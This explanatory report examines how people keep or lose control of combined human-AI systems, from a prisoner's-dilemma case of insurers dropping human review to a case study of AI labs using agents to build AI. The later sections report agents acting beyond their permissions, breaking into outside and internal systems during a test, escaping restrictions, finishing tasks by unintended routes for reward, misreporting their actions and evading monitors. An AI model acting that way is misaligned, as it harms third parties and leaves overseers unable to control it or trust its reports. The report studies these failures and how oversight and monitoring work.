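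**Preserved options.** The insurer could require every briefing to include a fairness target and the latest appeal results, whatever their ratings. This test would catch the problem earliest, perhaps in the spring, when the fairness target disappeared from the suggestions. No one would have to decide whether fairness or cost should come first. But someone would have to choose which options to protect, since a list of every possible target would be too long to read. An option can also stay on the list after everyone has stopped considering it, for example if the fairness target is on page nine.

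Preserving options is the most useful routine check of the four, because it doesn't depend on the judgement of someone whose goals may already have changed. Endorsement is still needed to decide whether a particular change was acceptable. The insurer could combine the two by having someone who doesn't read the briefings list the possible targets each January, with evidence from appeals for each one. If the manager chose cost targets again after reading the list, there would be much less reason to attribute the choice to the AI.

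## Steering the objectives of the whole system

Competition may prevent an insurer's managers from acting on their goals, even if they chose those goals carefully. For example, two insurers that sell similar policies might each have an AI that follows every instruction, and each must decide whether to keep paying people to review refusals. Human review is expensive, but it prevents scandals that make customers distrust the whole industry. The table shows the value of each combination of decisions to each company.

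| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

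Each insurer still controls its AI and could bring its reviewers back the same afternoon. But together the two companies tend towards refusals that nobody reviews, a system-level objective that no person or AI at either company chose. More obedient AI would not help, because it would leave all four outcomes unchanged.

### What would change the result

The insurers could agree to keep review and pay a penalty for breaking the agreement. Any penalty above 1 makes keeping review the better choice, whatever the other company does. With a penalty of 1.5, dropping review is worth 2.5 if the other company keeps it and 0.5 if the other drops it, while keeping it is worth 3 and 1. A regulator could achieve the same result with a fine, but if inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 4. Regulators would also want to read any private agreement closely, since insurers that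 cooperate on review could also collude on prices.

Repeated dealings can replace a penalty. Suppose each insurer keeps review as long as the other does, but drops it for good after a breach. If *δ* is the chance that they will still be competing next year, keeping review is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total, and dropping it is worth 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping review is at least as good when *δ* ≥ 1/2. If a breach takes two years to notice instead of one, *δ* has to be at least 0.71, because the insurer that cheats collects 4 for two years. Cooperation therefore depends on how quickly each insurer can see whether the other has dropped review.

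Different payoffs could also change the result. If customers paid more for decisions that a person had reviewed, dropping review alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. An insurer would then want to make the same choice as its competitor. It would keep review if it thought the competitor was more than two-thirds likely to do so, so a believable public promise from the competitor might be enough to persuade it.

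The AI might also improve so much that review added almost nothing. If both companies then got 3.5 without reviewers, dropping review would no longer be a trap for them, but it could still be one for customers, whose losses don't appear in the table.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say when people control a whole system of this kind. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018, and *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns these into advice for engineers.

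Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature but not humidity because its mercury rises and falls only with temperature. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and could do.

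One of their scenarios shows how a system can fail both conditions. An employer uses an AI to score video interviews, partly because it wants a more diverse workforce. Developers trained the AI on current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. Nobody, including the employer, receives an explanation of the scores. Even if the employer cared twice as much about diversity, the AI would still favour people who resemble current successful staff, so the scores don't track that reason for using it. Tracing also fails if nobody involved understands what the scores measure.

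The two insurers fail in a different way, because their managers understand exactly why review is disappearing and the outcome therefore meets the tracing condition. But even if both managers came to value careful review more, so that it was worth 3.5 to each when both kept it, dropping it alone would still be worth 4, and both would still drop it. The pair doesn't track a reason that both managers share, even though each office tracks its own manager's instructions.

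Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This would rule out blaming a reviewer for a target she can't change. By the same reasoning, a manager who can't afford to be the only one in the industry keeping review isn't fully responsible when it disappears, though she may be responsible for opposing a regulation that would have saved it.

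It can be hard to satisfy both conditions at once. Tracking may require an AI to adapt to new circumstances. But in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) warn that people will probably lose their moral understanding of an AI that adapts by itself. They propose that people and AI examine the system's behaviour together. Either can raise a concern, the person makes the final decision about any change, and the system records the reasoning. This could preserve tracing within a single insurer, but it would take time from people who understand the work, and competition between insurers discourages spending that time.

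### Following instructions while failing longer-term reasons

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons a system should respond to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car might respond correctly to every reason to brake or change lanes but not to its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

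The main example is an AI secretary that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. It declines meetings when the time is taken, the topic is minor or the request comes from a stranger. Students tend to ask at short notice, so their requests often clash with earlier commitments to journalists and collaborators. Each refusal is defensible, but over a week most of the people the secretary turns away are students, and the professor considers it her duty to supervise them.

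A hypothetical example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose 10 students and 30 other people ask for meetings, and the secretary declines 7 of the students and 6 of the others. Someone who checks the 13 refusals one at a time finds a good reason for each, and would only notice by comparing the groups that the secretary declined 70% of students and 20% of everyone else. So even if the professor had time to approve each action, doing so wouldn't protect her longer-term reasons.

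Baum and colleagues argue that the person overseeing an AI should set out a "normative agenda" before it starts work. The agenda would specify the purposes of the job, what the AI may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask her. She can't anticipate everything, so she looks for patterns in what the AI did and revises the agenda. For example, she might discover from the week's refusals that she expected students to come first but had never said so.

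Steering the objectives of the whole system requires three things of the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, and not only as fixed rules. The person who inspects the record of what the AI did must be able to read it, including patterns across many actions. Revisions must take effect before the next inspection. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a readable record may still be false.

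Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk system if nobody can meet these requirements for it. This seems right for the professor, who can answer her letters herself. But an insurer that postpones while its competitor goes ahead is in the same position as a company that is the only one to keep review.

Baum and colleagues' proposal also assumes that the system has a principal, a person in a particular role whose reasons it should track. They accept this limit because it helps explain whose reasons count. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp had objected that if some reasons are reasons for everyone, tracking them doesn't show who is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda contains the reasons that apply to someone because of her role, such as a supervisor's duty to her students. But the market in which the two insurers compete has no principal,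 so even if each insurer wrote an excellent agenda, neither agenda would govern what they do to each other.

### A theory of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who founded a research group in Prague on systems made of people and AI, thinks the mathematics for this kind of problem is missing, and explained why to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Companies contain departments, which contain people, and a person's mind may contain competing desires. Kulveit counts something as an agent if attributing goals to it is a short and efficient way to describe what it does. This is looser than the causal test this report uses elsewhere, but it lets him ask how agents at different levels affect each other.

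Game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two insurers. Kulveit wants a comparable theory for the relation between an agent and its parts. His clearest example is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, and their goals match the cult's almost perfectly, so comparing goals alone reveals no problem. Yet the members seem to have lost some of their ability to act as agents, and the cult has gained from it. The parts can also take so much power that the larger agent falls apart. In a family that works well, both the family and its members gain.

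A good theory would represent the whole and its parts as the same type of thing, so that it could apply to departments within companies and companies within states. It would describe how the whole and its parts influence each other. It would also give meaning to statements such as "the corporation wants its employees to be more loyal", in which one level has goals about another. Kulveit thinks it should cover agents with limited ability to reason, because an arrangement that is fair between equals may change if one of them becomes much smarter.

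| Existing approach | What it describes | What Kulveit finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Social choice theory | How individual preferences combine into a group decision | The result isn't usually an agent, and the theory can't easily describe the group's influence on its members |
| Markets | Traders set prices, and prices affect traders | Bids and prices carry too little of what people do to each other, and weaker parts may lose out |
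| Cartesian frames | Ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment | The agents have no goals |

Filan suggested another candidate, in which many small agents inside one mind bid to control its next action. Each agent regularly receives some money, so one that has been unlucky can eventually bid again. This would address the problem of weaker parts losing out, but the parts still interact only by bidding. Kulveit hopes to build on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make some of those predictions true. He describes the project as a moonshot and does not claim to have the theory yet.

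Kulveit thinks AI developers already face a version of the problem. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit points out that this also gave the journalist a famous story and followed Microsoft's instruction to be engaging, though most people saw it as a plain failure. When a company and a user want conflicting things, almost anything an AI does may serve one of them, and the instruction to "do what people want" doesn't specify how to combine their wishes.

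One objection is that the frame of nested agents is unnecessary. It may be more useful to ask only when we can treat a group as a single agent. With a precise answer, researchers could apply their theories of single agents to any group that qualified and ignore its inner levels. They might even be able to treat a person with conflicting desires as one agent, as most economists already do.

The insurers' game gives this objection some support. If dropping review together became so harmful that each company got 1.1 instead of 2, both would still drop it, because 1.1 is more than 1. The pair doesn't adapt to its joint result, so it isn't an agent pursuing that result, and ordinary game theory explains everything it does. A system can therefore tend towards an outcome without being a higher-level agent. The cult is a harder case for the objection. Treating the cult as a single agent would predict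 its behaviour well but would leave out what it does to its members, which people need to know if they are going to live inside one.

### Whether a group can be an agent when its people are not

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that groups of people and AI can be agents in their own right, even though the AI has no consciousness to share. It proposes three criteria: the parts must have compatible goals, contribute different abilities, and interact in a stable way. A doctor and a diagnostic AI might qualify if they worked together closely enough.

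The paper separates these groups from two more familiar cases. In a collection of trading programs, each program can be an agent while the collection has no goal. A human body is an agent, but its cells are not. In human–AI groups, both the whole and some of its parts can supposedly be agents.

The paper's criteria face two objections. The first is that if anything that contributes to a task counts as part of the agent, a person's notebook might count too. The paper replies that some contributions make up the thinking itself while others only assist it. The second objection is that a person can only use an AI, not act jointly with it, because the AI lacks lived experience and practical understanding. The paper replies that a group agent needs stable cooperation between its parts, not a shared experience. Both replies are plausible, but under the first, much of the difficulty lies in deciding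 which contributions make up the thinking.

Even if the paper is right, the people in such a group may not be agents. If wrongful refusals became more expensive, a company could adapt by changing its reviewers' targets. Reviewers who had to follow those targets would only be passing on the company's decision. If an AI also set the targets and the directors approved them automatically, the company could keep adapting even if no person in it did.

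The paper's criteria would not rule this out. Two of them, compatible goals and stable interaction, are easier to meet with reviewers who never disagree. The requirement for different abilities gives people a role, but they could fulfil it by supplying local knowledge while having no say in what the company does with it. Evidence that a hybrid group is a capable agent therefore doesn't show that its people are in control, and may sometimes be a reason to check whether they are.

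### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies this concern to whole societies. It starts from two reasons that large institutions serve people: people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions have always needed human work to produce, persuade and govern. The paper argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing that work, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

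Companies pay people because they need their labour, and they decide what to make based on how people spend their wages. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff will tend to lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose wages fall from 60 to 20 of every 100 units of income. Companies then have a third as much reason to make what wage earners want, unless those people have other income. Output could grow even as less of it went to meeting most people's needs.

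Culture has depended on people to create ideas, choose between them and pass them on. This gives some protection, because people can stop repeating ideas they notice are harmful. If AI writes most of the stories and news, and people spend more time talking to AI, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that repeat them. People might come to accept their own loss of influence, or even admire it.

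States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for policing and administration has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Citizens may still vote, but the government has fewer reasons to respect the result.

These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which can make it easier to replace more workers. Normally one institution can repair the damage another does, for example when a state taxes companies to support people who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's ability to demand such repairs will weaken when they most need them, until the loss can't be reversed.

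Kulveit drew a comparison with countries rich in oil or diamonds. A government that gets its money from natural resources needs its citizens less, and such countries are on average less democratic. Filan objected that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has huge mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit replied that those countries probably had decent institutions before they had resource wealth, and that he was describing an average tendency.

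This reply also offers some hope, because today's democracies, like Norway before oil, would already have their institutions when AI replaced most work. If good institutions protected Norway from the harms of oil wealth, they might also protect democracies from those of AI. But Norway's success is only partly reassuring, because Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army while it sold the oil, and AI could take over that work too.

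Another criticism is that people would still own the AI. Someone who lost a job but owned shares in AI companies could have a higher income than before, and companies would still compete for their money. This is a good reply to the idea that lower wages must make everyone powerless, but it works less well for people who own little. Owners would also depend on courts and governments to enforce their property rights, and those institutions would no longer need them for much else.

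The most serious criticism is that people with obedient AI would ask it to help. It could warn them early, find allies and draft the laws they need, so it is hard to see why they would let themselves gradually lose influence. Part of the answer is that in the insurers' game, both managers know exactly what is happening, but neither can stop it alone. However, agreements and inspections can change the outcome of the game, and AI might make both much easier.

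Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't measure how fast it would work. Their argument that people would lose bargaining power is more persuasive than their argument that the loss would be permanent. It would be permanent only if every remedy failed, including any that a frightened public might adopt while it still had most of its power.

### When removing people improves the result

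A company may drop its human reviewers to save money even if they improve its decisions, and it faces more pressure to drop them once they make its decisions worse. *Cyborg Periods*, a LessWrong post from Kulveit's research group, describes three stages that a field of work may pass through. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI together outperform either alone. In the AI period, people's contribution becomes "negligible to negative". Different fields reach these stages at different times, and some may never enter an AI period.

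Adding a human reviewer can make a result worse, even though she could accept everything the AI recommends, because she doesn't know in advance which recommendations to accept. Suppose an office uses an AI that makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 claims. A reviewer overrides 50 of its decisions, correcting 6 mistakes and reversing 44 decisions that were right, so the office now makes 48 mistakes. If she overrode only the 8 decisions on which she had information the AI lacked, and was right about 6 of them, the office would make 6 mistakes. Whether she improves the result depends on how often her overrides are right, so an office could try giving her better information before dismissing her.

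A commenter on the post proposed a test based on how best to spend a budget of $1,000. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, the best plan pays for both people and AI, even if the price of either changes tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

The post places chess in the AI period, but one reader cited claims that people using chess programs still beat programs alone in correspondence games, where players have days for each move. Someone replied that they doubted those sources and suggested that spending $1 million on more computing power would improve play more than the person did. Nobody settled the dispute. As the reply shows, people may lose their place while they are still useful, because an employer compares them with whatever else the money could buy.

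The commenter noticed a gap in the budget test. People's preferences and feedback remain valuable even when AI does all the work better, and the test does not make clear which period that describes. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules fix the goal, but in a claims office someone has to decide how to balance cost against fairness. A reviewer's disagreement may be the first sign that the balance is wrong, and an office that measures only speed and agreement with past decisions will record that disagreement as an error.

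The post also gives a reason for optimism. AI might speed up human coordination before it speeds up the work that gives AI more power. People could then use fairly limited AI to negotiate limits on stronger systems. In the insurance example, if AI inspectors could detect a breach after one year instead of two, the chance of still competing next year that the companies need to keep their agreement would fall from 71% to 50%.

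This is possible, but competition rewards the two kinds of AI differently. An insurer can profit immediately from a better claims AI, while an inspection system works only if a competitor accepts it too. AI that helps people coordinate could also help companies fix prices or help a small group take power from everyone else. The post doesn't predict which field will change first. It recommends speeding up some kinds of automation relative to others and getting much better at correcting course.

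### What experiments on hybrid groups show

Most of the evidence in this section so far comes from arguments and models. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review experiments on groups and ask which results also hold for groups that include both people and AI.

Hemmatian and colleagues expect performance to rise and then fall as the share of AI increases. Shirado and Christakis found in 2017 that adding a few bots that sometimes behaved randomly helped groups of people coordinate faster. A little randomness can free a group that has settled on a poor solution. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gonzalez and colleagues for the claim that trust, shared understanding and performance decline when people become the minority.

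These findings come from different studies, and the bots of 2017 were far simpler than today's AI. Hemmatian and colleagues say future experiments still need to trace the full curve. The results are a reason to test what happens as an office adds AI agents, but they don't identify a safe ratio.

Two studies of committed minorities have a similar limit, since neither tested a group that mixed people and AI. Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a minority could overturn an established convention among people once it reached about a quarter of the group. Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that groups made only of language models behaved in much the same way. If the same threshold applied to mixed groups, someone could reach it in a group of 30 people by adding 10 copies of an AI that never changed its position. People might follow such an AI more or less readily than an equally stubborn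 person, and these experiments don't show which.

Ashery and colleagues also found that language models with no individual bias could develop a strong shared bias by interacting. A group can therefore settle on something that none of its members favoured at the start, and testing each model separately would not reveal this. The study covered only groups made up entirely of AI, but an office whose agents exchange thousands of messages between human reviews could contain such a group.

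An AI can also influence a group by deciding who talks to whom. In an experiment by McKee and colleagues, an AI that rearranged the connections between people increased their cooperation. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that a badly chosen goal for such an AI would affect the whole network, because the AI shapes every member's contacts. In a company, whoever sets this AI's goal could have more influence over the outcome than a manager who instructs the other AI agents one by one.

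Much of the research on mixed groups consists of small, short studies in laboratories or with prototypes. It provides little evidence about a company over ten years, in which people leave, the AI changes every few months and salaries depend on the results. Hemmatian and colleagues label many of their predictions as conjectures, including the prediction that mixed groups will drift towards the speed of their AI members unless someone imposes pauses for people to catch up.

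### Whether close integration is the only stable arrangement

Some people think humans and AI should be bound together so tightly that neither can function alone. They argue that any looser arrangement would be unstable. Humans couldn't keep a very capable AI as a tool, because competitors who gave theirs more freedom would win, and they couldn't keep it isolated, because a useful AI would end up influencing decisions anyway. On this view, only mutual dependence would last and still leave humans with a say. Proponents often compare this to mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

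The comparison supports the claim that close partnerships can last, but not that both partners keep their freedom. The bacteria lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside the cell. They survived as parts of a larger organism, with no influence over where it goes. People could end up in the same position, needed for a particular function but with no say in anything else.

It is also unclear why AI would continue to need people. Our cells need mitochondria because nothing else does the same job as well. If people's contribution is replaceable, designers would have to create the dependence deliberately, for example by requiring several people to approve any large payment. That may be a good rule, but a company that drops it can move faster and gain customers. The partnership therefore faces the same competitive pressure that supposedly rules out alternative arrangements, and it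 would need the same agreements or laws to survive. If those can protect a partnership, they might also protect a looser arrangement in which AI remains a tool.

Tight integration can also remove the advantage of combining people and AI. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, mixed groups make better diagnoses than people or AI alone when their members make different mistakes. They also review a study by Shiiku and colleagues in which mixed groups kept a variety of ideas for longer than AI-only groups, because people introduced new ideas while AI preserved earlier ones. Both benefits depend on people continuing to think differently from the AI. A reviewer who reads only an AI's summaries, learns from its feedback and discusses hard cases with it will probably come to overlook the same things it does.

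The classification by Solé and colleagues suggests the same conclusion, since it includes a closely integrated pair that has lost the ability to correct itself. Defenders could reply that such a pair isn't a true partnership. But if "partnership" covers only arrangements that keep people in control, the claim that partnership keeps people in control is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide how closely to integrate.

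An insurer can integrate AI more closely into some teams than others. Its claims handlers could work with AI all day, while a small appeals team worked from the original files and never saw the AI's recommendations. The appeals team would be slower and sometimes wrong, but its mistakes would be less likely to match the AI's. It would also be the first department to close if a competitor operated without an appeals team, unless customers or the law gave the insurer a reason to keep it.

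## A worked case: AI laboratories that use AI to build AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are hybrid systems too. Their researchers work with thousands of AI agents to produce the next generation of AI. A claims office that loses control pays or refuses the wrong claims, but a laboratory may also build the fault into the AI it works with next year.

Both companies published unusually detailed accounts of this work in 2026. Most of the figures are self-reported, and the companies sell the products that the figures describe.

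### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, covers how much of the company's research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

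Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, so a person still chooses the task and supervises the result even when Claude "leads".

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If Claude overrates its own part, the 26% figure is too high, but the rise since February could still be real if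 Anthropic judged both months the same way.

Anthropic's better-known figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two figures are compatible because a researcher who specifies a program in detail leads the task even if Claude writes all the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review soon became the slowest step. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change.

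OpenAI measures effort instead of tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a useless experiment counts as much as a day it spends making a discovery.

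OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

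The main outside check comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers remained in control of the process.

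Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Part of the gap between 12 and the benchmark trend's 1.9 arises because the model was new, while the trend covers a year. But the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and much of the extra output may not make the next model better. The 1.9 figure is safer to rely on, although outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

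### Who decides what to work on

OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities", and that people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. As evidence, it cites a breakdown of its agents' output by type of work, in which high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces).

This is weak evidence about who sets goals, because a decision can be very short. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens recommending one experiment over another, and then a million tokens of code to run it. Planning is only 0.05% of its output, but if the research team accepts every such recommendation, the agent is choosing the experiments.

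Anthropic's index has a similar gap. If choosing the company's research direction were one of the index's 378 most detailed categories, and all counted equally, Claude could take over that choice and raise the index by only 0.26 percentage points. If Claude instead led the other 377 and people kept that one, the index would be 99.7% even though people still directed the company. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether people have lost control, although it shows how much they would have to supervise.

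A better reason to believe that people still set priorities comes from Anthropic's own findings. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic finds Claude still much worse at choosing which problems are worth solving than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But then people keep this decision because the AI is not yet good at it. If the next model is better, researchers will have the same reason to delegate priorities as they had to delegate code.

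Agents can also influence priorities before anyone delegates the job of setting them. OpenAI's researchers use agents to run and monitor experiments and analyse the results, then choose the next experiment based partly on that analysis. They are in much the same position as the claims manager whose AI suggested her targets and also wrote the report on how well they worked. OpenAI says that attendance has fallen at sessions where teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. This surely saves time, but it may also remove a chance for a researcher from another team to ask why anyone was running the experiment.

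The number of people who set priorities matters too. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic thinks it is already heading towards, in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. People would still be in control, but there would be far fewer of them to object to a project or refuse to work on it than in a company with thousands of employees.

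To find out who sets the goals, a laboratory could record who first proposed each project, how often people rejected an agent's proposal, and whether they had seen any evidence besides what an agent had selected. Neither company's published measures include this information.

### When a model goes beyond its instructions

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI calls staying within those limits "scope authorization".

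Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. These faults are worse together. If a model doesn't ask, the user can't stop an action beforehand, and if it then misreports the action, the user may not know there is anything to undo.

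Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off. OpenAI wanted to reduce "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but it may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. A similar problem appeared in experiments on steering smaller models, where adjusting one trait shifted others.

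Whether a model stays within its scope also depends on the test. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. Both results could be right, since a model may respect limits more often overall but break them more often in one kind of task. A company that chose only the first test would see the improvement without learning about the attacks.

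The shelved release is good evidence that people at OpenAI could notice a fault and act on it at some commercial cost. However, the decision covers only what customers receive. OpenAI is still working on the underlying model, and laboratories use their models long before the public does. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased models. A company that builds AI with AI needs a standard for internal use at least as much as one for release. OpenAI has moved some way towards this by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

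### How long OpenAI took to notice

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates of the attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's August 2026 coverage. The other dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and from *Research acceleration*.

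| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Agents gain access to some of OpenAI's own internal systems |
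| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and temporarily shuts down a service it uses for training |

OpenAI recognized its part in the attack nine days after it began, 23 days after the alert and about eight weeks after the first sightings. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

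Better sensors alone would not have prevented this. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and people with the authority to stop the test investigated its alert but misjudged what it meant. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether this was a lapse in vigilance depends on how much the staff could see at the time.

OpenAI's investigation also found that the company's training may have encouraged such behaviour. When their assigned tools didn't work, some agents finished the task in unintended ways and received a reward for it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents to break out of their environment, but the scoring favoured agents that finished. This is a system-level objective in a laboratory, and instructing each agent to behave would not have changed the reward.

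METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, which may be the most useful event for studying human oversight.

OpenAI noticed the next publicly reported escape much sooner. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

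A quick alert is possible only for behaviour that the monitors can detect. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

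Anthropic, whose models also broke into real systems during testing, has published figures on its own monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. Of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, the monitor blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

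A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations. Planting violations and checking actions at random would help distinguish the two.

### What the training pauses showed

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work more than once in 2026. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller runs when it announced the restart. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

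The September pause was broader. After the escape on the 20th, OpenAI stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks over the summer.

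These pauses are the clearest evidence that people could still stop the system. The work stopped when they ordered it to, and neither company reported that a model had resisted. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's August slowdown may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

The pause was narrower than the word suggests. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models because they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to these models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total computing power for the kind of training OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. OpenAI itself drew attention to this, and observed that computing power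 will naturally flow to other uses when new controls restrict one.

The restriction may still have worked, since it was meant to contain a particular model, not to slow research. But it shows that stopping one component can do little to stop the whole system from pursuing its objective. A laboratory could comply with every restriction on its most dangerous model and keep working towards a more capable one by another route.

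The September pause covered more of the company's work, but it lasted only 11 days, which OpenAI could withstand. In a pause of a year, it might lose customers, investors and researchers, and its growing dependence on agents means it would lose more. At 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, agents supply about three-quarters of the combined working hours, so a laboratory that stopped all its agents would lose much more than the use of its newest model.

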